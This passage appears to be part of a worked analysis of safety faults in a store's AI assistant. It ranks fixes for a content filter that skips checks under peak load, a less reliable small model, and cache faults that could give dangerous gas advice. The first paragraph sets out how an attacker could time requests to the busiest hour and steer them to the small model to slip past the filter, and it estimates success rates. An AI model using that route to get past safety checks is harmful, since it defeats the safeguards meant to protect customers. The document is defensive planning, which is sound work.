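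A determined attacker would do much better by sending requests in the busiest hour and steering them all to the small model. Half of these requests would go unchecked, and the filter would miss 1% of the rest. The small model would answer 10% of what got through, or about 50 out of every 1,000 requests sent. Replacing the small model with one as reliable as the large one would cut that number to 5. Giving the filter enough capacity to check everything would cut it to 1, and doing both would cut it to 0.1, so the store should add capacity first. Failing closed would cost nothing to set up, but it would turn away about 5,000 customers a day to stop five harmful requests, most of which the models would decline anyway.

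The cache faults rank above both because they endanger customers who have done nothing unusual, and bad advice about gas can kill. An attacker who gets forbidden answers out of this assistant gains little, since the store's models can't do anything that freely available ones can't. This part of the ranking is a judgement about the store's current models. If the store replaced the large one with a model that could write working exploits, the third fault would become the most urgent, and the store should stop failing open until the extra capacity was ready.

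After each repair, the owner repeats the test that found the fault. For the filter, this means another load test before the store's next big sale, because a filter that can handle an ordinary Saturday could start skipping checks again when the sale begins.
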